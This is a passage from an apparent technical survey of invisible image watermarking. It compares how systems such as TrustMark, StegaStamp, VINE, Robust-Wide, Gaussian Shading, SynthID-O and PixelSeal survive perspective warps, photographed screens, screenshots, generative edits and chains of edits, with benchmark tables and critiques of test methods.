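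The same two-step reading works for printed stickers. *Sticking Information in Plain Sight*, a project from Princeton, generates a pattern to match the surface the sticker will cover. In one example from the project, one network located the sticker in a photograph and another read 96% of the bits, enough to recover a 56-bit message with 40 parity bits.

### Perspective warps without a camera

A simulated warp shows how well an extractor works when only the perspective changes. Nurlanov and colleagues applied perspective changes of three strengths to 1,000 photographs of 512 × 512 pixels. The table gives bit accuracy for their system, VectorMark, and five existing systems.

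| System | Scale 0.1 | Scale 0.2 | Scale 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VectorMark | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| TrustMark | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.954 |
| HiDDeN | 0.824 | 0.795 | 0.777 |
| MaskWM | 0.986 | 0.743 | 0.555 |
| StegaStamp | 0.988 | 0.760 | 0.494 |
| VINE | 0.509 | 0.499 | 0.499 |

StegaStamp's accuracy collapses, which suggests that the test fed the warped pictures straight to its extractor, without the detector that normally flattens them. HiDDeN's accuracy falls slowly, but it misread 12% of the bits even in unedited pictures.

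VectorMark's resistance comes from training on strong geometric edits, which seems to have made it weaker against other edits. After JPEG compression at quality 50, it recovered only 65.5% of its 100-bit payload, while TrustMark, StegaStamp and VINE all recovered at least 99.8%. VectorMark still detected its watermark in 99.4% of the compressed images, at a false positive rate of one in a million, so it could confirm a registered number but not read an unknown one.

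TrustMark's score of 0.954 is far above the 0.51 that Fernandez and colleagues measured after a perspective change also labelled 0.3. The two tests probably used different warps. In a widely used image library, a scale of 0.3 moves each corner inwards by a random amount of up to 15% of the side, whereas Fernandez and colleagues describe 0.3 as the displacement of a corner along each edge.

In the perspective test, realignment with SyncSeal raised TrustMark's accuracy from 0.51 to 0.97, WAM's from 0.68 to 0.98, CIN's from 0.50 to 0.84 and MBRS's from 0.50 to 0.63. SyncSeal's corner estimates were off by an average of 8.3 pixels after the perspective change alone, but by 28.8 pixels when the picture was also blurred and by 90.2 when its contrast was also halved. Photographs of screens often combine such changes, so accuracy on them is probably lower than the results for perspective alone.

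If the agency already suspects which photograph a copy came from, it can align the copy with its own original. In the same study, classical software that matches distinctive points between two pictures had a corner error of 1.5 pixels after a milder warp, compared with 6.6 for SyncSeal. This method needs the original for alignment, but not for extracting the hidden data.

### What photographing a screen adds

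*NiMark* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a photograph of a screen by changing an image's perspective and brightness and adding sensor noise and moiré. Moiré is a pattern of bands that appears when the grids of screen pixels and camera sensor pixels almost line up. If each screen pixel covers 1.05 sensor pixels, the grids realign every 21 sensor pixels, so the bands are that far apart.

Tanvir, Dasgupta and Zhong (2026), in *TIACam*, imitate these bands in training by adding a wave to each pixel value:

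α · sin(2π(fₓu + f_yv) + φ)

Here u and v are the pixel's coordinates, α is the strength of the bands, fₓ and f_y set their spacing and direction, and φ shifts them. The bands can be coarse, so they interfere with the coarse patterns a designer would choose to survive compression. Perspective changes the apparent size of the screen pixels across the photograph, so the real bands bend and vary in width.

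Uneven light does less harm to many schemes. A gradual change in brightness is almost constant within a small block, so it barely affects a spread-spectrum reading. But a reflection that turns part of the picture pure white erases the watermark there.

Because these distortions influence one another, formulas describe them only roughly. *Sim-to-Real* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts with a simulated photograph and uses a second network, S2R, to make it look more like a real one. S2R learns from 900 real photographs of screens, which don't have to show the same pictures as the simulated ones.

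To isolate the effect of the simulation, the team trained the same watermarking network with three different simulations. With the formulas from PIMoG, a 2022 system, the extractor misread 6.2% of the bits in photographs taken straight on. The error rate was 5.1% with the more elaborate formulas of the SSDS method and 2.0% with S2R. PSNR was about 41 decibels in all three cases, so a stronger watermark doesn't explain the lower error rates.

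The improvement also held on other equipment. The team trained S2R on photographs from one phone and screen and tested it on others. Across all nine pairings of training and test equipment, the error rate was 1.6 to 2.6% for photographs taken straight on and 4.5 to 6.1% for those taken at 40°.

### Angles and distances

*Sim-to-Real* also compares S2R with complete earlier systems. The team photographed 100 small pictures with a phone on a tripod, 30 cm from a laptop screen. The table shows the share of wrong bits.

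| Camera position | StegaStamp | PIMoG | SSDS | S2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 4.6% | 3.3% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 40° to the right | 7.7% | 9.3% | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| 70° to the right | 9.8% | 11.7% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| 70° above | 13.8% | 8.3% | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| 70° below | 18.6% | 19.4% | 16.1% | 15.9% |

At 70°, the picture shrinks to about a third of its width or height in the photograph. Flattening stretches it back to its original shape but can't restore the lost detail. Perspective affects views from above and below equally, so the large difference between the last two rows must have another cause, probably how bright the screen looks from below or the light in the room.

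Distance mattered less than angle. Between 20 and 40 cm, the error rate stayed between 1.1 and 2.5% for S2R and between 2.9 and 4.7% for StegaStamp.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion-Resistant Image-Agnostic Watermarking for Multi-Screen Shooting*, obtained much better results. They photographed a laptop screen with an iPhone 12 from 20 to 40 cm away and at angles of 20 to 40°. StegaStamp read between 99.65 and 99.90% of the bits, and their own system, CoMSMark, read between 99.88 and 99.95%. The lowest score of the five systems was PIMoG's 98.40% at 30 cm. CoMSMark had a PSNR of 35.9 decibels and StegaStamp 27.2, so a watermark no longer has to be as visible as StegaStamp's to be read from a photographed screen.

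Tanvir and colleagues report the lowest accuracy for StegaStamp. They took over 300 photographs of screens and over 200 of prints, using various phones, monitors, backgrounds and lighting. With 100-bit payloads, the bit accuracies were:

| System | Photographed screen | Photographed print | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | 68.8% | 65.7% | 70.6% |
| PIMoG | 80.1% | 72.3% | 78.6% |
| StegaStamp | 91.2% | 91.3% | 93.9% |

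StegaStamp's error rate on photographed screens is thus at most 0.35% in one study, 4.6% in another when the screen is photographed straight on from 30 cm, and 8.8% in a third. Picture size is a likely reason for the difference. Chen and colleagues used pictures of 400 × 400 pixels, the size for which StegaStamp was designed, while the other two studies used 128 × 128, which leaves about a tenth as many pixels for each bit. The less controlled conditions in the third study probably raised the error rate further. An agency that wants to trace photographed copies should therefore test with small pictures and hand-held phones as well as with a tripod.

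*TIACam* and *NiMark* avoid visible changes by adding nothing to the pixels. TIACam computes features of the picture that change little when it is photographed, and stores a reference that turns those features into the chosen bits. It read 98.2% of 100 bits from photographed screens and 95.1% from photographed prints. The agency would have to keep a reference for every picture, which makes the method closer to a fingerprint than to a watermark.

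Similar pictures can also produce similar bits. Tanvir and colleagues generated 200 pairs of different pictures, each pair from the same caption, and registered one picture from each pair. When they tried to read the registered picture's bits from the other picture or from the caption alone, 84% of the bits matched on average. That is well above the earlier threshold of 74 matches out of 100, so this method needs a much stricter threshold.

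### Screenshots

A screenshot copies the picture from the computer's memory without a camera, so it adds no moiré, uneven light or perspective distortion. However, the viewing software has usually resized the picture to fit the window, and a website may compress the screenshot when someone posts it.

Most current systems survive both such compression and resizing. When Nurlanov and colleagues reduced pictures to 40% of their size, TrustMark, StegaStamp, VINE, MBRS and MaskWM all read at least 99.7% of the bits.

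Surroundings captured along with the picture are a greater danger to the hidden data. A screenshot of a whole window also includes menus, text and blank margins, so the picture fills only part of the frame. Nurlanov and colleagues simulated a simple version of this by shrinking each picture to 60% of its width and height and filling the rest of the frame with grey. Bit accuracy was 0.968 for MaskWM and 0.954 for VectorMark, but 0.502 for TrustMark and 0.498 for StegaStamp, about the same as guessing.

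This probably explains much of StegaStamp's 6% error rate in the *TIACam* screenshot test, which included meme-style crops placed on new backgrounds. A checker can often avoid the problem by trimming the screenshot to the exact edges of the picture before running the extractor. That isn't enough if the website has already cropped the picture to fit its page.

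## Edits made with generative models

An editing program built on a generative model takes a written instruction, such as "add a sailing boat", and draws a new picture based on the original. Filters and crops, by contrast, work on the existing pixels. Hidden data survives a generative edit only if enough of it carries over into the new picture.

### How the software redraws a picture

Most such editors are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing some of the noise at each step. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust-Wide*, describe how InstructPix2Pix, a 2023 editor that many watermark tests use, follows an instruction:

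1. An encoder compresses the picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, its latent version.
2. The model fills a second grid with random noise and cleans it up over about 20 steps. The latent picture and the instruction guide each step.
3. A decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

Stable Diffusion, which InstructPix2Pix is built on, compresses each 8 × 8 block of colour pixels from 192 values to four. The pattern hidden in the harbour photo has 64 independent signs in each block. Four values can't store both those signs and the scene, so most of the pattern is lost before the editing begins. The decoder then fills the water and sky with plausible new texture.

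All of this applies to the whole image. If someone asks a model to add a sailing boat to a photo of a harbour, the pier at the other end may look unchanged, but the model has regenerated every pixel in it.

### Replacing an area, restyling and changing content

Edits differ in how much of the old picture they are meant to keep:

- Local replacement, or inpainting, fills an area that the user has marked, such as the patch of water where the boat should go.
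- Restyling keeps the scene but redraws its texture and colours everywhere, for example as a watercolour.
- A content change adds, removes or swaps things on instruction, without a marked area. An extreme one turns the fishing harbour into a container port.

Local replacement should do the least harm, since it leaves most of the picture unchanged. Yao and colleagues tested this with watermarks that covered only part of each picture. Before any edit, the average evidence for MaskWM's payload corresponded to a chance-match probability of about one in 10¹⁷. After they pasted foreign content into a randomly placed area, the average evidence still corresponded to a probability below one in 500 million, even when the area overlapped the watermark by 70% or more.

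Inpainting an area of the same kind left almost no evidence of the watermark, and it made little difference whether the area touched the watermark. Copying the original marked pixels back everywhere outside the edited area restored the evidence to nearly its strength before the edit, so the damage came from the program redrawing the surroundings, which the user had not asked it to change. An editing program that always restored those pixels would keep most of the watermark.

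Watermarks in busy parts of the picture survived least well. After inpainting, MaskWM's bit accuracy was 0.56 where the watermarked area was smoothest and 0.50 where it had the most edges. Embedders are usually designed to use busy areas, which hide changes well, so making a watermark less visible can also make it less likely to survive this kind of edit.

### Why editing resembles blur

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, measured which parts of a hidden signal an editing model removes. They added a pattern in one band of frequencies to a picture, edited the picture with and without the pattern, and compared the results. Coarse patterns mostly survived, while medium and fine ones largely disappeared. Blurring has a similar effect, as the earlier table of wavelengths shows.

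The similarity is useful because running an editor inside the training loop takes a lot of memory and time. Lu and colleagues instead trained their watermark, VINE, with several kinds of blur and found that this made it more robust to real edits. VINE's embedder is itself an adapted image generator, which helps it produce changes that look natural.

The W-Bench benchmark includes both local and whole-image editing. Most of the existing watermarks its developers tested on it did poorly. Like Yao and colleagues, they noticed that editing models change backgrounds without being asked to.

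Blur only partly models generative editing, because the editor also generates new texture in place of the old. A watermark that tolerates a weaker signal can still fail when unrelated detail covers what is left of it. The results below for newer editors include several such failures.

### Training with an editor in the loop

Robust-Wide, Hu and colleagues' system, uses the approach that requires more computation, placing InstructPix2Pix itself between the embedder and the extractor during training. InstructPix2Pix edits each marked picture according to an instruction, and the extractor has to read 64 bits from the result. Computing a gradient through all 20 denoising steps would need too much memory, so the training program computes it through only the last three.

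The extractor also has to be trained on marked pictures that haven't been edited. When the team dropped this requirement, the extractor learned nothing and got half the bits wrong even on unedited pictures. The team's explanation is that an extractor trained only on edited pictures can't learn where the watermark is.

On 1,200 test pictures, Robust-Wide misread 2.7% of the bits after an edit, while a version trained without the editor misread 50%. The editor-trained watermark also changed the pixels nearly five times as much, with a PSNR of 41.9 decibels against 55.4. These larger changes may explain part of the gain, but not all of it, because MBRS and PIMoG had PSNRs of 44 and 35 decibels and still did little better than guessing.

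If errors were independent, an error rate of 2.7% would leave 18% of 64-bit payloads intact. The true share is probably higher, because Hu and colleagues found that errors were concentrated in the most heavily altered pictures. They consider those failures acceptable, since a picture that has changed so much is close to a new work.

The trained networks put most of the signal into coarse patterns, the kind that survived in Lu and colleagues' frequency test. These patterns lie along the outlines of people and objects and in the background.

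Robust-Wide's accuracy with other editors varies. It misread 1.0% of the bits after edits with ControlNet-InstructPix2Pix, a related program, and 9.3% after edits with MagicBrush, a version of InstructPix2Pix that tends to change pictures more. Ordinary edits can add to the errors. Changing the brightness before using InstructPix2Pix raises the error rate from 2.7% to 12.3%.

### PREEMPT: single edits

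PREEMPT (Tang and Bharati, October 2026) compares Robust-Wide with VINE, TrustMark and WAM on the same edits to paintings, faces and photographs of objects. The edits change content, attributes such as colour or material, artistic style, or spatial arrangement. A language model wrote four instructions for each of these categories, and the main results come from edits made with InstructPix2Pix. The table gives bit accuracy after one edit.

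| System | Payload bits | Content | Attribute | Style | Spatial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-Wide | 64 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.950 | 0.975 | 0.971 |
| VINE | 100 | 0.945 | 0.899 | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.903 |
| TrustMark | 100 | 0.899 | 0.866 | 0.859 | 0.852 | 0.869 |
| WAM | 32 | 0.894 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.837 | 0.817 |

Edits to an image's content did the least harm to the watermarks of all four systems, and edits to its style did the most harm to those of three. A new object can leave much of the picture close to the original, while a new style replaces texture everywhere.

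Robust-Wide's lead may be partly due to its training, which used the same editor as the test. VINE was trained mainly on blur, and TrustMark and WAM were not designed for edits made from instructions.

WAM's average of 0.817 is also worse than it sounds. It means about 26 correct bits out of 32, while the earlier one-in-a-million test for an expected payload requires 30. TrustMark averaged 87 correct bits out of 100 and needs only 74, so the news agency could usually confirm a number it already suspected. It could seldom read an unknown one, because TrustMark's error-correcting code repairs at most five errors and the average payload had 13. (The test itself ran with the code switched off.)

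### PREEMPT: chains of edits

People often edit a picture several times, so Tang and Bharati also applied four edits in a row. Simple chains repeat one category, such as four changes of style. Mixed chains combine instructed edits with ordinary ones such as compression or cropping. After each edit, the study reports

survival ratio = bit accuracy after the edit / bit accuracy before any edit

All four watermarks started at a bit accuracy of 1.000, and guessing gives about 0.5, so a completely lost watermark still has a ratio of about 0.5. A ratio of 0.8 therefore means that accuracy has fallen 40% of the way to chance. The same baseline also raises the study's summary score, the area under the survival curve. A watermark that vanished completely at the first of four edits would still score about 0.56 out of 1.

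The watermarks lost accuracy gradually as the edits accumulated. In a smaller test by Hu and colleagues, Robust-Wide's payload was still readable after three rounds of InstructPix2Pix edits, although errors increased with each round.

PREEMPT also reports that the first semantic edit causes 63 to 93% of the total loss in simple chains. That figure applies to a different kind of protection, faint noise meant to disrupt the editing model, and not to watermarks. In mixed chains, an ordinary edit may well do the most damage to Robust-Wide and VINE, since both lose their payload after a crop or a flip.

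### Newer editors

The editing models used in PREEMPT, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and InstructPix2Pix, date from 2022 and 2023. Results for FLUX.1 Kontext, released in 2025, are much worse. *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* found that only 16 to 24% of watermarks were still detectable in edited bedroom scenes, 34 to 42% in churches, and 61 to 75% in everyday photographs. VINE's bit accuracy ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, compared with 0.90 in PREEMPT.

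The editing instructions probably explain part of the difference between the scenes. Those for bedrooms and churches changed the type of scene, for example by turning a church into a Gothic cathedral, while those for everyday photographs included lighting changes and small additions. But the everyday photographs were also larger, at 512 pixels on a side instead of 256, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of image size.

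The same researchers tried to recover the hidden data by retraining the extractors of VINE and TrustMark on edited bedroom scenes. Detection stayed between 15 and 23%, even when they increased the number of training edits from 400 to 3,200. The extractors improved on the training pictures but not on new ones.

The researchers conclude that the edit erases the information, and they cite a limit from information theory. If an edited picture retains I bits of information about a random payload of B bits, then for any extractor

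chance of a wrong payload ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / B

For example, if 20 bits of information about a 100-bit payload remain, no extractor can recover the whole payload more than 21% of the time. The formula is sound, but the experiment doesn't measure how much information remains. All the training edits came from 50 photographs, which made memorising easy, and the original extractors still read slightly more than half the bits correctly. An extractor trained on a larger and more varied set might recover more.

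Training the editor to preserve the watermark worked far better. This method, SafeMark, minimises a weighted sum of two losses. One is the difference between the trained editor's output and the original editor's, and the other grows when the watermark's extractor misreads bits in the output. The adjustment applies only to the last six of FLUX.1 Kontext's 28 steps, when the layout is settled and only fine detail remains. Applying it to all 28 steps made the results drift away from the requested edit.

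With SafeMark, 98 to 100% of the watermarks stayed detectable. Two checks rule out the possibility that the new editor learned to add its training payload to every picture. After editing, the detector flagged at most 1.1% of unmarked pictures. When a picture carried a random payload not used in training, the extractor recovered 92 to 99% of it. Some edits lost fine texture, such as brush strokes and streaks of rain.

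This approach works only if the company running the editor cooperates, and a news agency can't control which editor its readers use. In these experiments, each watermarking system also needed its own separately trained version of the editor.

### Patterns in the starting noise

A watermark in a generator's starting noise doesn't have to depend on faint pixel values, because the noise influences the composition of the scene.

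*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) introduced a well-known way to hide a watermark in the starting noise of a generated picture. The program takes the Fourier transform of the noise and fills a circular area around the lowest frequencies with concentric rings of fixed values. It then transforms the noise back and generates the picture as usual. The watermark appears only as small differences in layout, which look like ordinary random variation.

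To detect it, software runs the model backwards from the finished picture. Each generation step changes the picture only slightly, so the program can reverse it approximately without knowing the original instruction. It then computes

distance = (1 / |M|) · Σ |kᵢ − yᵢ|

where M is the circular area, kᵢ are the ring values and yᵢ are the recovered ones. A small distance means that the picture is marked.

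*Gaussian Shading* (2024) stores a payload in the noise. The program encrypts the payload so that its bits look random, then uses each bit to decide whether a noise value is positive or negative. Normally distributed noise is positive or negative with equal probability, and the size of each value stays random, so the noise has the same distribution as before.

Stable Diffusion's starting noise has 16,384 values for a 512 × 512 picture, so each bit of a 256-bit payload can appear 64 times. The extractor recovers the noise, decrypts the signs of its values and takes a majority vote for each bit. If only 60% of the signs are still correct, about 95% of the payload bits are recovered correctly.

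### Why these watermarks can outlast an edit

*Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking* (Lee and Cho, 2026) reports how often four watermarks could still be detected after editing, at a false positive rate of 1%. HSQR, which Lee and Cho designed, puts a binary pattern into the Fourier transform of the noise from which the image is generated. ZoDiac adds a ring pattern like Tree-Ring's to a finished picture by adjusting the picture until the noise recovered from it contains the rings.

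| System | Prompt-to-Prompt | InfEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 25% | 32% |
| ZoDiac | 75% | 86% |
| HSQR | 99% | 100% |
| Gaussian Shading | 100% | 98% |

Prompt-to-Prompt works out the starting noise of the old picture and then generates the new one from it, so a pattern in the noise can survive. HSQR and Gaussian Shading also survived InfEdit, which starts from fresh noise, so the finished picture itself must contain enough of a trace for InfEdit to carry over.

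*The Semantic Imprinting Hypothesis*, the source of these figures, proposes that a watermark survives such an edit if the detector can read it reliably beforehand and the editor preserves the features that carry it. Those features could be textures, local statistics or the arrangement of objects. Until someone identifies them, the second condition is true almost by definition. Lee and Cho acknowledge that the experiments don't test it directly. They propose measuring the share of watermarks detected before an edit that are still detected afterwards.

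Tree-Ring's poor result seems to have little to do with editing, because its detection rate in this study was already low on unedited pictures. Lee and Cho attribute this to a mathematical flaw. In the Fourier transform of real-valued noise, the value at (−u, −v) is the complex conjugate of the value at (u, v). Tree-Ring's pattern breaks this symmetry, so the program has to discard part of the pattern when it converts the noise back to real numbers. But Fernandez and colleagues detected every unedited Tree-Ring picture at the same false positive rate in their SyncSeal tests, so the flaw can't be the whole explanation.

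### Payload, cropping and reading time

Watermarks in the starting noise have drawbacks that watermarks in the pixels mostly avoid. They are best suited to generated pictures, so they are of little use for the agency's photograph. ZoDiac can mark existing pictures, but Lee and Cho report that embedding the watermark takes over seven minutes per picture.

A Tree-Ring watermark carries no message, so a detector can only tell whether it is present. An operator could give each customer a different ring pattern, but *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) notes that a detector can tell few of these patterns apart. In Lee and Cho's comparison, which included ordinary edits such as compression, the detector identified the correct Tree-Ring pattern out of 2,048 only 12.5% of the time. HSQR reached 99.5% with 8,192 patterns, though that many patterns can encode only 13 bits.

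Gaussian Shading carries 256 bits, but *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) points out that it needs a separate encryption key for every picture, all of which the operator has to track. Reusing one key makes the pictures less varied. When Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026) generated 60 pictures for each of 60 prompts with a fixed key in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, a standard measure of diversity fell by 9%. *Gaussian Shading++* offers a version designed to work with a fixed key.

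Resistance to cropping varies by method. RingID, an improved form of Tree-Ring that uses the whole noise grid, identified the right pattern in 97% of pictures after a mild crop but 56% after the tightest one. HSQR stayed above 99% after both crops. It places its pattern in the middle of the noise grid, which most crops keep.

Reading the hidden data is slow because the detector has to run the model backwards. Lee and Cho measured 4.1 seconds per picture, compared with the 25 milliseconds reported for TrustMark. At those speeds, a website checking ten million pictures on one graphics card would need about 16 months with the slower method and about three days with TrustMark.

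PhaseMark, also by Lee and Cho, avoids this delay. It changes the latent version of a picture just before the decoder turns it into pixels, and it can also mark finished pictures. Embedding takes 0.14 seconds and detection takes 0.05. However, its most robust setting has a PSNR of only 31.7 decibels, and PhaseMark is not one of the four systems in the editing test.

### Choosing among finished pictures

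Yossef and colleagues (November 2026) leave both the noise and the pixels alone. Their program generates several candidates for the same prompt and uses a secret key to choose which one to release:

1. A neural network summarises each candidate's content as a list of numbers. The team trained it to give similar summaries to edited copies of one picture and different summaries to separate pictures made from the same prompt.
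2. The program turns each summary into a short code, for example of eight bits.
3. The secret key assigns every possible code a random score between 0 and 1.
4. The program releases a candidate with a high score. The selection rule corrects for codes shared by several candidates, so that each candidate has an equal chance when averaged over all possible keys.

The detector computes the code and score of a picture and reports a watermark if the score is at least τ. Unmarked pictures have random scores, so the false positive rate is 1 − τ. If all N candidates have different codes, the program simply releases the one with the highest score, and the detector finds it with probability

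1 − τᴺ

With 16 candidates and a false positive rate of 20%, the calculated detection rate is 97%. The measured rate was lower, at 82%, because similar candidates often share a code. At a false positive rate of 1%, even 32 candidates with different codes would give a detection rate of only 28%. Yossef and colleagues prove that no method of choosing among N unmodified candidates can have a detection rate above N times its false positive rate.

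An edit that preserves a picture's content tends to preserve its code. The team made 80 local edits with a generative editor and compared detection at a false positive rate of 20%. The version with 16 candidates detected 70% of the edited pictures, against 60% for Tree-Ring and 37.5% for Gaussian Shading. The eight-picture lead over Tree-Ring could easily be chance. The version with 32 candidates, which used longer codes, detected more pictures before the edits but fewer afterwards (66%), because a small change in content is more likely to alter a longer code.

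Gaussian Shading's result is hard to reconcile with the 98 to 100% that Lee and Cho report at a much stricter false positive rate. The two studies used different editors, and both of Lee and Cho's editors were based on Stable Diffusion, the model family that generated the pictures. Watermarks in the starting noise may therefore survive best when the editor is closely related to the generator.

The single-picture detection rates are too low for most uses, so Yossef and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of several pictures from the same source, such as a social media account. With 32 candidates per picture, the average over ten unedited pictures separated marked from unmarked sets almost perfectly. The method also works with generators that give no access to their internals. With OpenAI's image service and eight candidates per picture, a randomly chosen set of five marked pictures scored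 higher than an unmarked set 98% of the time.

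## Several edits at once, and how current systems compare

A copy of a picture found online has usually been edited more than once. The reader in the harbour example crops and brightens the photograph, and the social network then shrinks and compresses it. A watermark can survive each of these edits separately but be unreadable after all of them, because each edit uses up some of the total distortion the watermark can tolerate.

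### How small losses add up

The table shows how three edits affect the earlier spread-spectrum bit, which uses 256 coefficients and stands out from the picture's content by a factor of 4. The results apply if the extractor knows where to read and errors are independent.

| Edit | Factor | Wrong bits | 100-bit payloads without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 1 in 32,000 | 99.7% |
| Halving the brightness | 4.0 | 1 in 32,000 | 99.7% |
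| JPEG with a step of 29 | 3.7 | 1 in 9,000 | 99% |
| Crop to half the area | 2.8 | 1 in 430 | 79% |
| All three, ending with JPEG | about 2.1 | about 1 in 60 | about 19% |

Multiplying the three edits' separate survival rates predicts that 78% of payloads survive the whole chain. The actual rate is much lower because the losses combine before the extractor decides on a bit. The crop leaves each bit with half as many coefficients. Darkening does no harm alone, but it shrinks the hidden signal while JPEG's quantization step stays the same size, so rounding does more damage. If the compression came first, the later darkening would shrink the rounding errors along with the signal.

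The calculation also leaves out rescaling, although many websites resize cropped pictures to a standard width. If a site enlarges the half-area crop back to 512 pixels, the middle of each edge ends up about 75 pixels from its original position. The extractor then has to realign the picture using a signal that the other edits have already weakened.

A fainter watermark can survive single edits almost as well as a stronger one but do worse when edits are combined. *Pixel Seal* reports results for a fainter version of its watermark, which raised the PSNR from 47 to 50 decibels. The fainter version's bit accuracy was only one percentage point lower than the original's after compression and three points lower after geometric edits. After darkening, cropping and compression in sequence, it was eight points lower, at 0.86 instead of 0.94.

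### Google's comparison of eight watermarks

In October 2025, Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O, the version of Google's watermark offered to partners, with seven published alternatives. They marked 10,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection, resized to 512 × 512 pixels, and applied 30 edits in six groups. They tested every edit at both random and worst severity. For each system, they used a single threshold that gave an average false positive rate of 0.1%.

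SynthID-O and WAM each produce a detection score. For the other systems, the team counted how many bits matched a known payload. The table gives the percentage of marked pictures detected at random severity, then at worst severity. Where tied scores allowed a range of results, the table shows the midpoint.

| Edits | SynthID-O | StegaStamp | TrustMark-Q | Video Seal 1.0 | WAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
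| Payload bits | 136 | 100 | 100 | 256 | 32 |
| Colour | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 81 / 84 |
| Noise | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 98 | 100 / 100 |
| Overlaid text and logos | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Loss of quality | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 |
| Spatial | 100 / 100 | 25 / 16 | 41 / 26 | 68 / 52 | 84 / 76 |
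| Combinations | 100 / 98 | 50 / 27 | 65 / 21 | 85 / 31 | 96 / 56 |
| All 30 edits | 100 / 100 | 72 / 67 | 79 / 69 | 89 / 77 | 91 / 83 |

The five systems perform similarly under noise, overlays and loss of quality. They differ much more under spatial edits, such as rotations and crops, and under combinations of edits. In the worst combinations, SynthID-O's detection rate was 98.06%, while the other four systems in the table had rates of 21 to 56%. InvisMark and TrustMark-P, which are not in the table, had rates of about 7% and 4%.

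Detection is much easier after milder combinations of edits. When the severity of the edits was random, WAM detected 96% of the pictures and Video Seal 1.0 detected 85%. An agency that expects light crops and ordinary compression could use either system, but it would miss many heavily edited copies.

StegaStamp's low spatial score suggests that the comparison ran its extractor without the network that normally flattens the picture first. If so, the score understates how well the complete system handles rotated pictures.

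### Detecting a watermark and reading its payload

SynthID-O, the best-performing system in the test, also lost much more to combined edits than to single ones, and its bit accuracy fell more than its detection rate. After the worst combinations, its bit accuracy was 89.46%, or about 14 wrong bits out of 136. In every other group of edits, bit accuracy was at least 97.6% even at the worst severity.

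At that error rate, the earlier capacity formula gives about 70 usable bits, which is more than enough for a registry number if the operator reserves much of the payload for error correction. WAM's bit accuracy was 71.9%, which leaves fewer than five usable bits. The other three systems in the table scored between 58 and 63%.

A separate detection score also helps find damaged watermarks. When Gowal and colleagues counted matching payload bits instead, SynthID-O's detection rate in the worst combinations fell from 98% to about 92%, and WAM's from 56% to about 38%. So a detector can correctly report that a picture carries a watermark even when the number inside it is no longer readable.

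### Visibility and the limits of the comparison

In human ratings, SynthID-O caused the smallest increase in reported flaws, followed by Video Seal 1.0, InvisMark and WAM, so a more visible watermark is unlikely to explain its lead. In a stricter test, trained raters saw the marked and unmarked versions side by side and could pick out the marked one for every system except SynthID.

Picture size does not explain SynthID-O's lead either. The main test used pictures of 512 × 512 pixels, the size SynthID-O works at, while most of its rivals work at 256 × 256. When Gowal and colleagues repeated the test at each system's preferred size, SynthID-O still detected 99.7% over all edits at worst severity, against about 79% for both WAM and Video Seal 1.0.

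The bigger reservation is that Google ran the test itself. Its engineers chose and tuned the 30 edits while developing the watermark, so SynthID-O may have been optimized for them. Google ran the rivals with their published weights and default settings. Only partners have access to SynthID-O, so outsiders can't easily check the result. The comparison also leaves out PixelSeal, the strongest open competitor, which came out two months later.

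### PixelSeal's chain of three edits

The PixelSeal paper tests nine systems on one fixed chain of edits, which halves the brightness, crops to half the area and compresses at JPEG quality 40. Similar chains go back at least to Stable Signature in 2023. The table shows results for seven of the systems on 1,000 generated pictures of 1,280 × 1,280 pixels. The last column gives the chance that random bits would match the payload at least as well as the recovered bits did on average after the chain.

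| System | Payload bits | Bit accuracy, compression | Bit accuracy, geometric edits | Bit accuracy, chain | Chance match after the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelSeal | 256 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1 in 10⁵⁰ |
| InvisMark | 94 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1 in 10²² |
| Video Seal 0.0 | 96 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 1 in 10⁷ |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| WAM | 32 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 1 in 40 |
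| TrustMark-Q | 100 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 1 in 8 |
| MBRS | 256 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1 in 3 |

Ranking the systems by compression alone would be misleading, because TrustMark-Q and MBRS kept almost every bit after compression but nearly none of the information after the chain of edits. The crop probably caused most of TrustMark-Q's loss, since a crop of almost the same size did similar damage on its own in the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues.

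InvisMark had a higher bit accuracy than PixelSeal, and did again on a set of 100 photographs (0.98 versus 0.94). PixelSeal still gave far stronger evidence of a match because its payload is almost three times as long. Video Seal 1.0 also has a longer payload than its predecessor, so it gave stronger evidence despite a lower bit accuracy. It matched about 177 of 256 bits on average (69%), above the 167 needed to confirm an expected payload.

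InvisMark's success is hard to reconcile with Google's results, in which its bit accuracy was only 57% after combinations of random severity and 53% after the worst ones. The PixelSeal test used one chain of edits at a fixed setting, whereas Google used a whole group. InvisMark also scored only 0.77 on geometric edits in the PixelSeal test, so it evidently survives a central crop much better than some other displacements. A system's results can therefore be very strong or very weak depending on which chain the tester picks.

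As with Google's comparison, the developer of the leading system designed this test, and PixelSeal's training included crops, brightness changes and JPEG.

### From WAVES to WARP

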